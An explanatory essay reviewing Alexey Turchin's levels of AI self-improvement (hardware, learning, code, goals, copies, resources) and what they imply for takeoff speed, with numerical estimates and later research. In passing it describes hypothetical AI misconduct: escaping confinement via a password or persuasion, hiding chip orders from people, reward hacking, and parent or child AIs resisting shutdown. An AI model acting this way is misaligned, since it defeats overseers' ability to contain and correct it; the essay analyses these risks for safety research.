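# Alexey Turchin's levels of AI self-improvement and what they imply for takeoff speed

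## At which levels could an AI improve itself?

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI could make itself more capable, then use the added capability to improve itself again. The mathematician I. J. Good described the possibility in the mid-1960s, reasoning that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines. Later writers on AI risk made the idea central to their accounts of *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff would leave people little time to notice and correct a mistake in the AI's goals.

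Alexey Turchin (2018), who writes on global catastrophic risks, complained in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* that people often use the term "self-improving AI" as "magic words" which explain everything. He pictured an AI as a stack of levels, from hardware at the bottom to the final goal at the top, and asked how much it could gain by changing each one. The abstract on PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, lists four levels (hardware, learning, code and goals). The highlights of a draft he posted for comment on the forum LessWrong add copies of the AI and outside resources, making six. Both put the number of sublevels at about 30. The paper seems never to have got past the draft stage, since Turchin's publication list on PhilPeople shows no journal for it and PhilArchive records only two versions, both dated March 2018. The earlier version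 is by Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) and the later one by Turchin alone, though the two had already cited the work as a 2017 manuscript in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*.

### What counts as self-improvement

Turchin starts from AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". He argues that an AI would have little use for the whole range and would work on the abilities that serve its own goal. An AI built to make paperclips might get better at tricking people or building machinery, but it would not work on poetry. An agent's chance of success also differs from task to task, so its ability is not a single number. An AI could raise its typical result, fail less often, carry a skill over from one kind of task to another, or get better at improving itself. A *gain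 factor*, the number by which an improvement multiplies an AI's power to reach its goals, reduces all of this to one figure.

Turchin defines *improvement* as any process that makes an agent better at consistently reaching its goal, whoever carries it out. In *self-improvement*, the agent changes itself. *Recursive self-improvement* is a series of such changes in which the results of earlier ones help to make later ones, and *meta-improvement* is an increase in the agent's ability to improve itself. For example, if a programmer moves a chess program to a faster computer, that is improvement. If the program adjusts how it evaluates positions, that is self-improvement. If it then plays better practice games and uses them to adjust itself further, the process is recursive. If it finds a better method of adjusting itself, that is meta-improvement.

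This is a looser notion of recursion than most writers use. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves the word for a system that "gets better at getting better", which is closer to Turchin's meta-improvement. Yampolskiy writes that such a system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns, and its improvements would grow with time. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an agent that merely improves itself gets a linear succession of gains, while one that improves its ability to improve gets exponentially more from each step. A series of improvements in which every gain is smaller than the one before would still satisfy Turchin's definition, so the word "recursive" in his text does not by itself imply a fast takeoff.

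Turchin thinks an AI would need three things to begin improving itself: a model of the world that includes itself, access to its own source code and the skill to understand and write code, and the conclusion that its final goal calls for self-improvement. Even a harmless goal could lead to that conclusion. The AI might judge itself too weak for the task, want to be certain of success, or expect someone to switch it off before it finished. The goal might also be open-ended, like improving human conditions. The AI would not need general intelligence, and a system much better at writing code than at other tasks could start earlier. Turchin's example is Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed around 1980 that applied its rules of thumb to the rules themselves. Turchin considers such uneven systems extremely dangerous because they could not model people or understand what people want.

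### Hardware

More or better hardware is the simplest way for an AI to improve, and Turchin gives more numbers for it than for any other level. He expects serial speed, which is how fast a processor completes steps that must happen in sequence, to increase by a factor of 2 to 5 at most in the early stages. It is limited by heat and by the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit of information. To go further, the AI would need long and expensive research into materials, which Turchin thinks it couldn't do until it was at least a *mild superintelligence*, his term for an AI about as capable as all of humanity combined. The early factor of 2 to 5 would presumably have to come from faster processors that people already make.

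Running on more machines could bring a gain of 100 to 1,000 times or more. The gain depends heavily on where the AI starts, since a program on a single desktop computer can plausibly find a thousand others, while one that already fills a data centre will struggle to expand that much. Splitting up the work also reduces the gain, because the machines must exchange results and some steps must wait for others. Turchin expects the same gain of 100 to 1,000 times from special-purpose chips, such as Google's tensor processing unit for neural networks. The AI would need money, access to a chip factory and at least a month for manufacturing, and a large order might expose it if it were hiding from people. An AI that runs on such chips from the start already has most of this gain.

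Turchin gives no figure for a change in basic components as large as the moves from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He thinks an AI could make such a change only after it far outperformed human civilization.

These factors mostly describe computing power. A thousandfold increase in computing power need not make an AI a thousand times more successful at reaching a goal, and Turchin states the factors without converting them into gains in success.

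Whether better hardware leads to further improvement depends on how the AI gets it. Yampolskiy does not count buying hardware as recursive self-improvement, because a system that buys more memory of the type it already has will run better without getting better at improving itself. A system that engineered a faster type of memory would qualify. Turchin describes this harder route as a cycle in which the AI gathers knowledge about new hardware and later builds it. He places the cycle late, once the AI can design chips better than the best collective human effort. Under his looser definition, bought machines could still contribute to recursion if the AI used them to look for better code.

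### Learning

Turchin defines learning as acquiring knowledge without large structural changes. Definitions of self-improving AI usually exclude it because most narrow systems learn, but Turchin includes it. He notes that the line between learning and structural change is hard to draw for neural networks, because training changes the numerical weights that determine what a network does, which comes close to changing its program.

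Raw data and routine training make up the lower part of this level. An AI that understood human text could read millions of books quickly. Training a network takes a lot of computation and data, and people may have to label some of the data. Experiments supply facts that theory alone cannot, but they are slow because some processes in the world run at fixed speeds. Simulations are quicker but still expensive. Turchin thinks neither suits a *young AI*, his name for a self-improving AI before it gains decisive power over the world.

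At a higher level, a small fact or rule can make a large difference. Turchin gives the example of a password that lets an AI out of the computer confining it. An AI might also acquire an accurate model of its own structure, which has to be much smaller than the AI itself and must avoid an infinite regress of models within models. It might study computer science and the theory of self-improvement, or apply expertise from one field to another. This level also includes rules about rules. Eurisko had them, and people have them in logic and Descartes' method, which help with many kinds of problem. For learning to learn, Turchin cites neural network experiments that OpenAI published in 2018 and Harry Harlow's 1949 work with monkeys.

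In this upper part of the level, learning feeds back into improvement, because an AI that understands how AIs work may find a radically better design for itself. A *boxed* AI, one that its makers keep confined, can also improve this way. New rules about rules need less testing than new code and are less likely to cause a crash. Turchin guesses, without deriving the range, that learning and such rules together might raise a boxed AI's intelligence by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

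Turchin's main evidence for the power of learning is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned games such as chess and shogi by playing against itself. It surpassed the best humans after several hours of training. Its play improved while the training procedure its designers had written stayed the same, so the improvement was not recursive. Yampolskiy, following the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls this non-recursive optimization, in which one component of the system optimizes another.

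AlphaZero shows that learning alone can carry a system past human level. But it fits badly with Turchin's claim that low-level learning provides the most data and has the lowest impact on capabilities, because AlphaZero improved through low-level learning on a very large scale, with no new rule about rules. It is also a favourable case, since Turchin ties the power of self-play to games with a clear reward signal, and few tasks outside games have one as clear as a win at chess. Elsewhere, an AI could imitate people until it reached tasks that no person had done. It would then have to practise on real problems of growing difficulty.

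### Code

Many people imagine self-improvement as an AI rewriting its own code, which Turchin calls the "Holy Grail" of recursive self-improvement. He adds that much code rewriting is not real self-improvement. Some programs, such as DeepMind's PathNet, already choose the layout of a neural network for a given task. Others make existing code faster or find mistakes in it. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, can optimize their own code, but he writes that the gain levels off at around 20 per cent.

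That figure comes from Yampolskiy, who states it more tentatively. He describes a program that optimizes other programs for speed and imagines running it on its own source code. The first pass might bring "perhaps" 20 per cent and the second 3 per cent, for a combined gain of a little under 24 per cent, and after a few more passes the gain would be zero. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the reason for the plateau is sound. This kind of optimizer preserves what a program does, so running it on itself produces an optimizer that finds the same savings sooner, and the next pass has hardly anything new to find.

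An AI could go further by writing new modules and subprograms. Turchin suspects that an AI able to write any module it needed would already have to be generally intelligent. He thinks the method is fairly safe for the AI, as long as the subprograms do not become agents with their own goals. He expects no recursion from it, because a new tool for a new task does not make the AI better at improving itself. The exception would be a tool that affects every level at once, as the invention of writing did for people.

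To make large gains, an AI would have to change its core, the part of the code that runs all the time and executes the *master algorithm*. Turchin takes this term from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos and uses it for the main principle of information processing that produces an AI's intelligent behaviour. The AI could rewrite its existing core, rearrange its architecture (the relations between its parts), or write a new AI from scratch on a different design. A new master algorithm seems to Turchin the most effective and radical change. He imagines replacing a neural network with a Bayesian system, or a symbolic AI with a quantum computer running AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a universally intelligent agent. The AIXI example cannot work as stated because AIXI is uncomputable, even on a quantum computer, which could at best run an approximation.

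None of these deeper changes has a number in the text. All of them are risky for the AI, because it may crash if it edits running code, and it creates a possible rival if it builds the new version on another machine.

Yampolskiy agrees that recursion has to come mainly from this level. He writes that hardware speeds a system up, but meta-improvement requires novel algorithms. He is less sure that any system could find them. A system could search every possible program for one it can prove is better, but this is not feasible in practice. Or it could design a successor and test it, as a scientist would. In 2015, Yampolskiy considered it the field's fundamental open problem whether any system, however capable, can deliberately build one more capable than itself.

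Turchin doubts that an AI would gain more and more by moving up through levels of meta-improvement, or improving its ability to improve. Meta-improvement can mean planning future improvements better or adopting an architecture that is easier to change. One level higher, the AI would look for better ways of identifying changes like these. Levels beyond that are harder to define, and Turchin cites a remark by Yudkowsky that only three meta-levels are meaningful. Turchin also gives the example of the Soviet school of "methodology" around the philosopher Georgy Shchedrovitsky, whose members tried to create a new method of thinking by applying their method to itself. On his account, which he admits is simplified, they wrote an enormous amount and achieved very little in practice. He argues that solutions become too abstract to use as the levels rise, and that an AI that kept climbing might never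 return to its task. He expects an AI to see this and stop. One school of philosophers is weak evidence for how machines would fare, especially since an AI could often test whether a new way of learning works. Still, nothing in the definition of meta-improvement guarantees that the next level up will help, and the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who assumes it will.

### Goals

Turchin defines improvement relative to a fixed goal, so changing an AI's goal does not make it better at reaching the original one. Most of what he describes at the level of goal changes is therefore a way for self-improvement to go wrong.

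Turchin writes that nobody knows how to encode a goal in an AI correctly, and that the failures depend partly on the form the goal takes. If the goal sits in a black box that issues rewards, a capable AI could send itself the reward signal without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. Turchin expects that the AI would probably halt afterwards, which would be a catastrophe if it were governing the Earth by then. If people state the goal in words, their meaning may change as the AI's picture of the world changes. For example, a robot told to remove all spheres from a room may conclude that a human head is a sphere.

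The goal can also change by accident. Turchin does not think an AI would change its final goal on purpose, but after a large change of architecture it might have to encode the goal in a new way. A mistake in the new encoding would be permanent, because the AI would then be pursuing the mistaken goal and would have no reason to correct it.

Subgoals form the plan for reaching the final goal, and they have to change as circumstances do. A better plan can make an AI more capable with the same hardware, knowledge and code. An AI with the goal of curing a disease might do far better if it stopped testing drugs one at a time and first built a good model of the cell. In his table of guesses, Turchin lists a large gain from changing subgoals. He gives no argument for this in the text and focuses instead on the danger, using the example of a paperclip maker whose subgoal is to convert the Earth into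 a paperclip plant. He also counts an AI's decision to start improving itself among the conditions for the whole process. That decision is itself a new subgoal, which links subgoals to recursion, though Turchin leaves the link implicit.

### Copies, resources and organizations

In the levels so far, the AI is a single program improving itself. Turchin observes that the strongest optimization processes in history, evolution and science, have consisted of many interacting agents, and an AI might also use many agents. It could build narrow AIs as helpers, which would add some capability without recursion. The AI should keep these helpers simple enough to control.

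Full copies are more powerful but cause more problems. Gains from parallel work typically grow only logarithmically, so going from 100 copies to 1,000 adds no more than going from 10 to 100. The copies might also fight each other. In their chapter on military AI, Turchin and Denkenberger warn that an AI could end up spending most of its resources preparing for wars, including wars with its own copies. As safeguards, Turchin proposes a control system that the AI does not duplicate and a theory of cooperation good enough for it to rely on its copies. How the copies work together may matter more than how many there are. Human institutes become less effective per person as they grow, but they also compete with and check one another, as in peer review. An AI with thousands or millions of copies could try to organize them as a virtual scientific institute or a market of ideas.

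Outside resources such as money, energy, allies, territory and a good public image help an agent reach almost any goal, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008. Acquiring them does not change the agent, so by Turchin's definitions it is improvement but not self-improvement. Resources are on the list because an AI can use them to improve itself at the other levels. For example, it might hire a programmer to write a module or check for errors, or offer a bounty for the best version of a function, much as the Bitcoin network pays people for computation.

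A company that employs programmers and uses AI is similar to an AI that hires programmers, and Turchin suggests treating the whole company as the self-improving system. His main example in 2018 was Google, which had neural networks that designed other neural networks and made chips for its own AI software, though people still did many of the steps. He finds several loops in such a company. It uses its money to hire the best people, who make the best products, which bring in more money. Its customers supply data, which trains better AI, which attracts more customers. This is recursion in his sense, since nobody can design a modern processor without a powerful computer. The company can improve no faster than the people in these loops can think.

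Yampolskiy had considered the same arrangement three years earlier and was reluctant to call it self-improvement. The software gets better, but the scientists who write it are not enhanced, so he classed it as *indirect* recursive improvement. He and Turchin differ mainly in where they draw the boundary of the "self". Turchin's wider boundary makes it easier to see that an AI that works with its company may outperform one that has rebelled, because the rebel must spend resources on escaping and hiding.

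Humans also do a smaller share of the work now than when Turchin wrote. According to *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes for Boaz Barak's course on AI safety at Harvard, models increasingly contribute to their own development by optimizing architectures, generating training data and automating research. The speed of human thought no longer limits the steps that models take over.

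## How much could the levels add up to without recursion?

Turchin estimates that the levels could multiply an AI's power about a billion times. He counts roughly 30 sublevels and supposes that an AI could double its power at each, which gives 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The highlights of the draft he posted for comment mistakenly give the figure as "2E30", which in scientific notation would mean 2 × 10³⁰. An AI that started at the level of one person would then equal a billion people. Turchin thinks this would exceed the combined intelligence of humanity, since most people are not scientists and do not contribute to it directly. He concludes that an AI could become a mild superintelligence without recursive self-improvement.

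The calculation assumes that recursion brings no gain. It also assumes that returns at each level grow only with the logarithm of the effort and soon flatten, so it counts only one doubling per level. Finally, it assumes that the levels are independent, so their gains multiply.

Leaving out recursion is deliberately pessimistic, because any gain from it would raise the total. Turchin bases his claim that returns flatten partly on a 2010 model of self-improving programs by Matt Mahoney, though he calls the general claim rather vague. He also cites Amdahl's law, under which the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole. He offers less support for multiplying the gains. He notes that making something twice as good and then three times as good makes it six times as good, and he adds an example from computer chess.

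Turchin observes that the total depends most on the number of levels, which depends on how finely one divides them. His table of guesses has 20 rows, which would give a total of about a million. The lists in his text run to roughly 40 items, which would give about a trillion. Splitting one item into two doubles the result without changing anything about the AI. Reward hacking, a changed interpretation of the final goal and a changed final goal also don't belong in the count, because they are failures under Turchin's own definition of improvement. Without them, the total falls to about 134 million.

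### Turchin's guesses for each level

Turchin also guesses a separate gain for many of the sublevels. He says the guesses for a young AI combine to around 10³³, but that this "can't be taken as a meaningful prediction". The table below reconstructs the figure, with "millions" taken as one million and "1000s" as one thousand.

| Level | Guesses for a young AI | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Serial speed 3; more machines 1,000; special-purpose chips 100 | 3 × 10⁵ |
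| Learning | Passive learning 1,000,000; active learning and simulations 1,000,000; important new facts 1,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Code | Optimization and debugging 2; new subprograms 10; new core 100; "meta-meta" changes 10 | 2 × 10⁴ |
| Goals | Changed subgoals 1,000 | 10³ |
| Copies | More AIs 1,000 | 10³ |
| Resources | Other types of resources 1,000 | 10³ |
| All levels | | 6 × 10³³ |

The guess for more machines ranges from 1,000 to millions, and the table uses the lowest value. With a million machines, the total would be a thousand times larger. The entry for "meta-meta" changes is recursive by Turchin's definitions, so it should not be in a non-recursive total, but leaving it out lowers the total only tenfold.

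Nearly half of the 33 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) come from learning, and only about four come from rewriting code. Turchin says that the history of computing and the recent success of neural networks support his figures for hardware and learning, but that the gains from rewriting code are much harder to estimate. However, he does not derive either of the two gains of a million that he assigns to learning, and they conflict with his estimate that a boxed AI would gain only a factor of 10 to 1,000 from learning.

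Turchin gives the same range for the combined effect of all the cheap and quick improvements open to a boxed young AI, assuming a gain of several times per level. Threefold gains at six levels would multiply to 729, so the range is at least consistent with a handful of independent gains. He thinks an AI at this stage could probably talk its way out of confinement but would not yet be a true superintelligence. The range is easier to believe than 10³³, and it also shows that the AI could not reach the billionfold total at the start. Many of the 30 doublings require money, machines or freedom that a boxed AI does not have.

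### When gains multiply

Thirty doublings could produce a total gain of 2, 31 or about a billion, depending on how the levels combine. Gains multiply when each one applies to all of the AI's work. If an AI moves to chips that are twice as fast and also finds a method that needs half as many operations, it finishes four times as many tasks in the same time. Thirty such doublings give a gain of about a billion. If a job instead has 30 steps of equal length and each doubling speeds up only one of them, the whole job takes half as long, so the gain is 2. If each improvement adds a separate source of ability as large as the original one, the total is 31 times the original.

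Even if the gains do multiply, the total depends heavily on the gain per level and the number of independent levels. With a gain of 1.5 per level instead of 2, thirty levels give a total gain of about 190,000 times. If each level doubles performance but only ten are independent, the total is 1,024 times.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported a real case of a gain that shrank in this way. Its coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up one kernel, a small routine that chips run repeatedly, by about 23 per cent. The company used the kernel in training its Gemini models, and total training time fell by about 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5 per cent.

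Some of Turchin's levels also overlap. An AI needs a thousand machines to run a thousand copies of itself at full speed, and Turchin describes copying as a form of parallel computing. Yet his table has separate factors of 1,000 for more machines, more AIs, and other resources, which include money to buy machines.

Dependence between levels can also help the AI. A large dataset is of little use without the hardware to train on it, and a new architecture may be able to exploit both. In such cases the combined gain is larger than the product of the gains each change would bring alone. But the AI then has to make several changes before it benefits much, whereas with thirty separate doublings each change would help on its own.

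### The evidence from games

Turchin uses chess to argue that gains flatten within a level and multiply across levels. A chess program searches a tree of possible moves, and the depth it reaches grows with the logarithm of the number of positions it examines. Parallel search becomes less efficient with more processor cores. Turchin also says that Elo, a rating of a player's strength based on wins and losses, rises more slowly than search depth. He infers from these three points that Elo grows approximately as log(log(log N)), where N is the number of cores.

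This function is almost flat. If going from 1,000 to a million cores added some number of Elo points, then with natural logarithms, adding the same number again would take more than two billion times as many cores.

Published measurements show far better returns. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks with the AlphaZero method to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The best agents gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, until they played perfectly. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, also found that Elo rises with the logarithm of compute in Connect Four and Pentago. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points to similar evidence from historical chess and Go programs. When Elo rises with a single logarithm of compute,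 each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

These results mostly concern training compute, whereas Turchin was writing about the cores a program uses while it plays. Jones also varied the amount of search during play. Each network's performance eventually levelled off as search grew, which supports Turchin's view that returns on one level flatten. But before that point, search was almost as valuable as training. A tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in compute during play.

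In the triple logarithm, Turchin also seems to have mistaken a slow decline in the efficiency of parallel search for logarithmic growth in total speed. For the decline, he cites *Scalable Distributed Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Yoshizoe, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2011), which tested a search method that judges moves by playing many partly random games to the end. In the best case, 12 cores were 10 times as fast as one core, and 1,200 cores were 741 times as fast. The speed-up per core fell from 83 to 62 per cent of the ideal, but total speed kept growing almost in proportion to the number of cores.

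Turchin relies on the same experiment for his claim that gains from different levels multiply. He says that more cores and faster processors together had an effect equal to the product of their separate effects. But Yoshizoe and colleagues ran all their processors at 2.93 GHz. They varied the number of cores, the shape of the game tree, and the length of each random game, which was either 0.1 or 1 millisecond.

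The shorter games could stand in for faster processors. In the same best case, shortening the games let a single core play about 9.5 times as many per second, and using 1,200 cores alone gave a speed-up of 741. If these gains multiplied, the two changes together would give a speed-up of about 7,100. The measured figure works out at about 3,100, less than half of that, because communication between cores takes up more of the time when the games are short. These speed-ups were measured on artificial game trees, and Yoshizoe and colleagues left tests of the parallel program in actual games for later work.

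Jones's trade-off between training and search is better evidence for Turchin. If ten times the training always replaces about 15 times the search, then the two contribute to Elo separately and their contributions add. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so adding points multiplies the odds of winning. The gains from these two uses of compute therefore multiplied, at least until the agents reached perfect play. Experiments with board games can't settle whether the gains from a better chip and a better subgoal would also multiply.

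### What a billionfold gain would mean

The estimate also needs a unit. Turchin suggests something like Elo, on which an intelligence that is ten times better would win with odds of 10 to 1. Those odds correspond to a difference of 400 Elo points, so a billionfold gain is about 3,600 points, and a gain of 10³³ would be more than 13,000.

A difference of 500 points means odds of about 18 to 1, so ten times the training compute made Jones's Hex agents about 18 times better in Turchin's sense. This partly answers the worry that gains in computing power may not turn into gains in success, but only for games and only up to a ceiling. On a nine-by-nine board, Jones could train an agent to perfect play in under three hours on a single graphics card, and after that no improvement at any level could help it. The distance between random and perfect play grew by about 500 points with each step in board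 size. An AI can gain 3,600 points only at a task where perfect play is at least that far above its starting level.

Converting odds into an equivalent number of people is harder. Leaving draws aside, a chess champion rated 2,800 has odds of nearly 1,800 to 1 of beating a club player rated 1,500. It doesn't follow that the champion could do the work of 1,800 club players, or that 1,800 club players together could match the champion.

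Jones describes a toy model in which the conversion would hold. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with ten times the compute then wins with odds of 10 to 1, as in Turchin's rule. If intellectual work consisted of independent attempts, and the best one were easy to recognize, a billionfold gain would equal a billion people making one attempt each. Some searches for a drug or a proof may come close to this, but in most science people build on each other's results.

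The threshold for mild superintelligence could also be much lower than a billionfold gain. If adding people brings only logarithmic gains, as Turchin expects of adding copies of an AI, humanity as a whole is far less than a billion times as capable as one person, and a much smaller gain would match it. Turchin also points out that an AI only has to be good enough to win at a given task, and that extra power beyond that point makes no difference. This seems more useful for judging danger than a comparison with a number of people. For example, an AI that wanted to escape from its makers would need to be better than their security.

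### Later results and estimates

The smaller guesses in Turchin's table look reasonable beside at least one measured result. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), built by researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, is a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own program and tests the new versions, while the language model inside it stays the same. Its success rate on SWE-bench, a test made up of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. That raised its odds of success from 1:4 to 1:1, a fourfold gain. Turchin guessed a twofold gain from optimizing code and a tenfold gain from writing new subprograms. However, each version of the agent wrote the next one, which makes the process recursive in Turchin's sense, so the gain without recursion may be smaller.

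The larger totals can be compared only with other estimates. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how far AI could improve before reaching physical limits. They measure progress in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. If a new training method needs a tenth of the computation for the same result, effective compute rises tenfold. This unit solves a problem that Turchin left open, because software and hardware gains multiply by definition.

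Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could raise effective compute by a factor of about 10¹² (their summary has 10¹³). They assume that the first AI at the level of top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train. A human learns with about 10²⁴, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would gain a factor of 10⁵. They think exceeding the brain's efficiency might gain another factor of 10⁷, with very wide uncertainty. Better chips could contribute a factor of 10⁶, and more chips a factor of 10⁵ with the energy available on Earth. Capturing all the Sun's energy would contribute another factor of 10⁹. Multiplied together, these gains come to 10²³ on Earth and 10³² with the whole Sun.

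These are upper limits for AI that improves itself recursively, so a non-recursive estimate should be well below them. Turchin's figure of a billion is well below them, but his 10³³ is above the limit for an AI with the Sun's entire output, even though he assigns it to a young AI that has not yet gained power over the world. The comparison is rough because he does not measure in effective compute, but it is still a good reason to take his warning about 10³³ seriously and use the billion instead.

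Even 10¹² is a smaller gain in capability than it looks. Davidson and colleagues note that in recent years AI developers have needed about a thousandfold increase in effective compute for each jump like GPT-2 to GPT-3 or GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, all the possible gains from software amount to about four such jumps, and a billionfold increase amounts to three. Three jumps beyond human level could well produce a mild superintelligence, but that depends on what each jump brings, which we can't learn from the multiplication. Davidson and colleagues also find it fairly plausible that rapid progress in software would slow down after about a thousandfold gain, or one jump, and that further progress would then require better chips and new factories.

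## What would slow self-improvement, and what does that imply for takeoff speed?

Turchin's billionfold estimate leaves out recursion. He thinks recursion could add much more, but he expects it to be slow and to endanger the AI itself.

### Testing each new version

After changing itself, an AI has to test whether it has improved and whether the change introduced hidden faults. Turchin calls this testing the most time-consuming part of self-improvement, because the number of possible internal states rises exponentially with the number of variables. For example, ten on-off switches have about a thousand combinations, and twenty have about a million. He concludes that a more complex AI needs exponentially more testing, or it will collect bugs with each round of self-improvement and become unreliable.

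Turchin takes an example from the chess programmer Sergey Markov. To confirm that a new version of a chess program is 1 per cent better, a programmer must run more than 10,000 games against the old version, which takes about a day on a home computer. Turchin imagines a result of 5,050 wins to 4,950. If the programs were equal and no games were drawn, the number of wins would have a standard deviation of 50, so this result is one standard deviation above chance. The new version would do at least this well about one time in six even if it were no better. A version that truly wins 50.5 per cent of its games needs about 40,000 games before its expected number of wins is two standard deviations above half. Halving the advantage quadruples the number of games, to 160,000. Draws reduce the role of luck, so if 60 per cent of games were drawn, about 16,000 would be enough for a version with an average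 score of 50.5 per cent.

Large gains take far fewer games to confirm. A version that wins 60 per cent of its games needs only about 100. A twofold gain in Turchin's sense means odds of 2 to 1, which would show up in about 36 games, or five minutes on the same home computer. At a task like chess, then, testing would mainly slow small refinements, because an AI could confirm a doubling of its power almost at once.

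Rare failures take more testing to rule out. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI fails less than once in a million tasks, a tester needs about three million tasks in a row without a failure. This number depends on how rare the failures have to be, not on how complex the AI is. The amount of testing would grow exponentially with complexity, as Turchin suggests, only if the tester had to check every internal state. Such growth is more plausible for faults that random tests would probably miss because they appear only under one unusual combination of conditions.

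Once an AI surpasses people, there are also no tasks of known difficulty left to test it on. Yampolskiy describes testing intelligence above one's own level as an unsolved problem. Turchin suggests that the AI could compete against a copy of itself, as AlphaZero did, though he worries that a contest between powerful copies could spread to the outside world. The method also requires a clear winner, which philosophy and long-range forecasting do not provide.

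### Yampolskiy's other obstacles

Yampolskiy argues that no change is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area always brings a loss in another. This is too strong, since a program that does the same work in half the time has lost nothing. His point applies better to changes in what a program can do. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, the AI needs some way to compare the two versions overall.

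He also compares bugs to mutations. Harmless bugs are hard to detect, so they can build up over many generations until the system breaks down or misjudges the quality of its next version.

Another obstacle is that an AI may be too simple to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand how its own brain works. Yampolskiy adds that an AI that starts with a full understanding of itself could lose it as it becomes more complex. The limits of proof may also be an obstacle. By Löb's theorem, a consistent mathematical system rich enough to describe its own proofs cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that accepted only proven changes might therefore be unable to approve a successor that reasons as it does. It could still rely on tests, as human engineers do, and accept some risk.

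Yampolskiy sketches a proof that deliberate recursive self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program can turn itself into one that solves a problem, then it could already solve that problem. Here, a program's ability means everything it could do given unlimited time. What matters in practice is how much it can do in a day or a year, and the argument does not show that this cannot increase.

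### Testing time and the shape of takeoff

Chess games are independent of one another, so playing 40,000 of them on 40,000 computers takes no longer than playing one. An AI with enough computers can therefore shorten most of its testing by running tests in parallel, but it cannot speed up a single long test this way. To learn how a new version behaves over a month of work in the outside world, it has to wait a month or rely on a simulation.

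Turchin suggests a model in which exponential growth in the necessary tests balances exponential growth in the AI's power, but he says its use depends on unknown parameters. For example, suppose each cycle of improvement doubles an AI's power, including its speed at testing, and testing takes up the whole cycle. If the amount of testing also doubles each cycle, every cycle takes equally long and power grows exponentially. If the amount quadruples, each cycle takes twice as long as the last, and power grows roughly linearly. If the amount grows by only half, each cycle takes three-quarters as long as the last. Infinitely many cycles would then fit into four times the length of the first, and the AI's power would grow without limit within that time.

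Mathematicians call such a date a vertical asymptote. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought in August, shows that a process that moves in separate cycles can have one only if the cycles shorten fast enough for their total time to stay finite. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, meet this condition, but cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, do not. A fixed gain per cycle is enough to produce an asymptote when the condition holds, but no finite gain per cycle, however large, can produce one when it fails. The paper concludes that explosive growth is by default faster than exponential but without an asymptote.

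The paper does not discuss testing, but if every cycle must include a test with a minimum length, cycles cannot keep shrinking toward zero, which rules out an asymptote. Takeoff could still be fast, because if every cycle took a week and doubled the AI's power, the AI would be about a billion times more powerful after 30 weeks.

### Editing a running program

Turchin also thinks an AI could accidentally stop itself while editing its own code, because a program may crash if it changes the instruction it is executing. He calls this the risk of halting. It is unrelated to the halting problem in computer science, which concerns whether a general method can predict if a program will ever finish. He argues that a program cannot know exactly which line it is on, because it has already moved on by the time it has the answer. The AI would therefore have to edit a copy, restart from it, and keep some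 way of returning to the original if the copy fails.

This seems manageable as an engineering problem. Software companies routinely install a new version beside the old one, switch over, and switch back if something goes wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine also creates and tests new versions of its code without overwriting the one in use. In a neural network, much of what an AI would change is in the numerical weights, which a separate program can load from a file. The greater difficulty is that two versions of the AI would then exist.

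### Parent and child AIs

Turchin calls the original the *parent AI* and the new version, running on its own computer, the *child AI*. The parent has to test whether the child is more capable, whether it has bugs or is likely to halt, and whether it shares the parent's goal. If the child fails, the parent must be able to switch it off before it can resist, or must have built it so that it does not want to resist. If the child passes, the parent has to switch itself off. The child might resist being switched off because it correctly judges itself the better version, and the parent might decide to keep running.

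The parent therefore faces the same safety problem that its human makers faced, with a child that may be more capable than it is. It could first run the child in a simulation, but this takes a lot of computation. The smaller the improvement, the easier the child is to control, but the more tests it takes to demonstrate the gain.

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many AIs would refuse to take the risk. Giving its successor the same goal would not always protect an AI. If each wants to maximize the paperclips that it produces itself, the two will compete for metal. Training both with the same reward function may not help either, because an AI can learn a goal other than the one its training rewards. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal, while its successor came to value casting it. Salib cites an experiment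 in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Its training environment always had more chests than keys. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half of them were useless.

Salib ranks three abilities by difficulty. Seeing the danger in a more capable AI is the easiest, improving an AI is harder, and making sure the improved AI shares one's goals is the hardest. If AIs acquire these abilities in that order, an AI able to improve itself would already understand why it should not. He predicts that progress would level off at roughly human level, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

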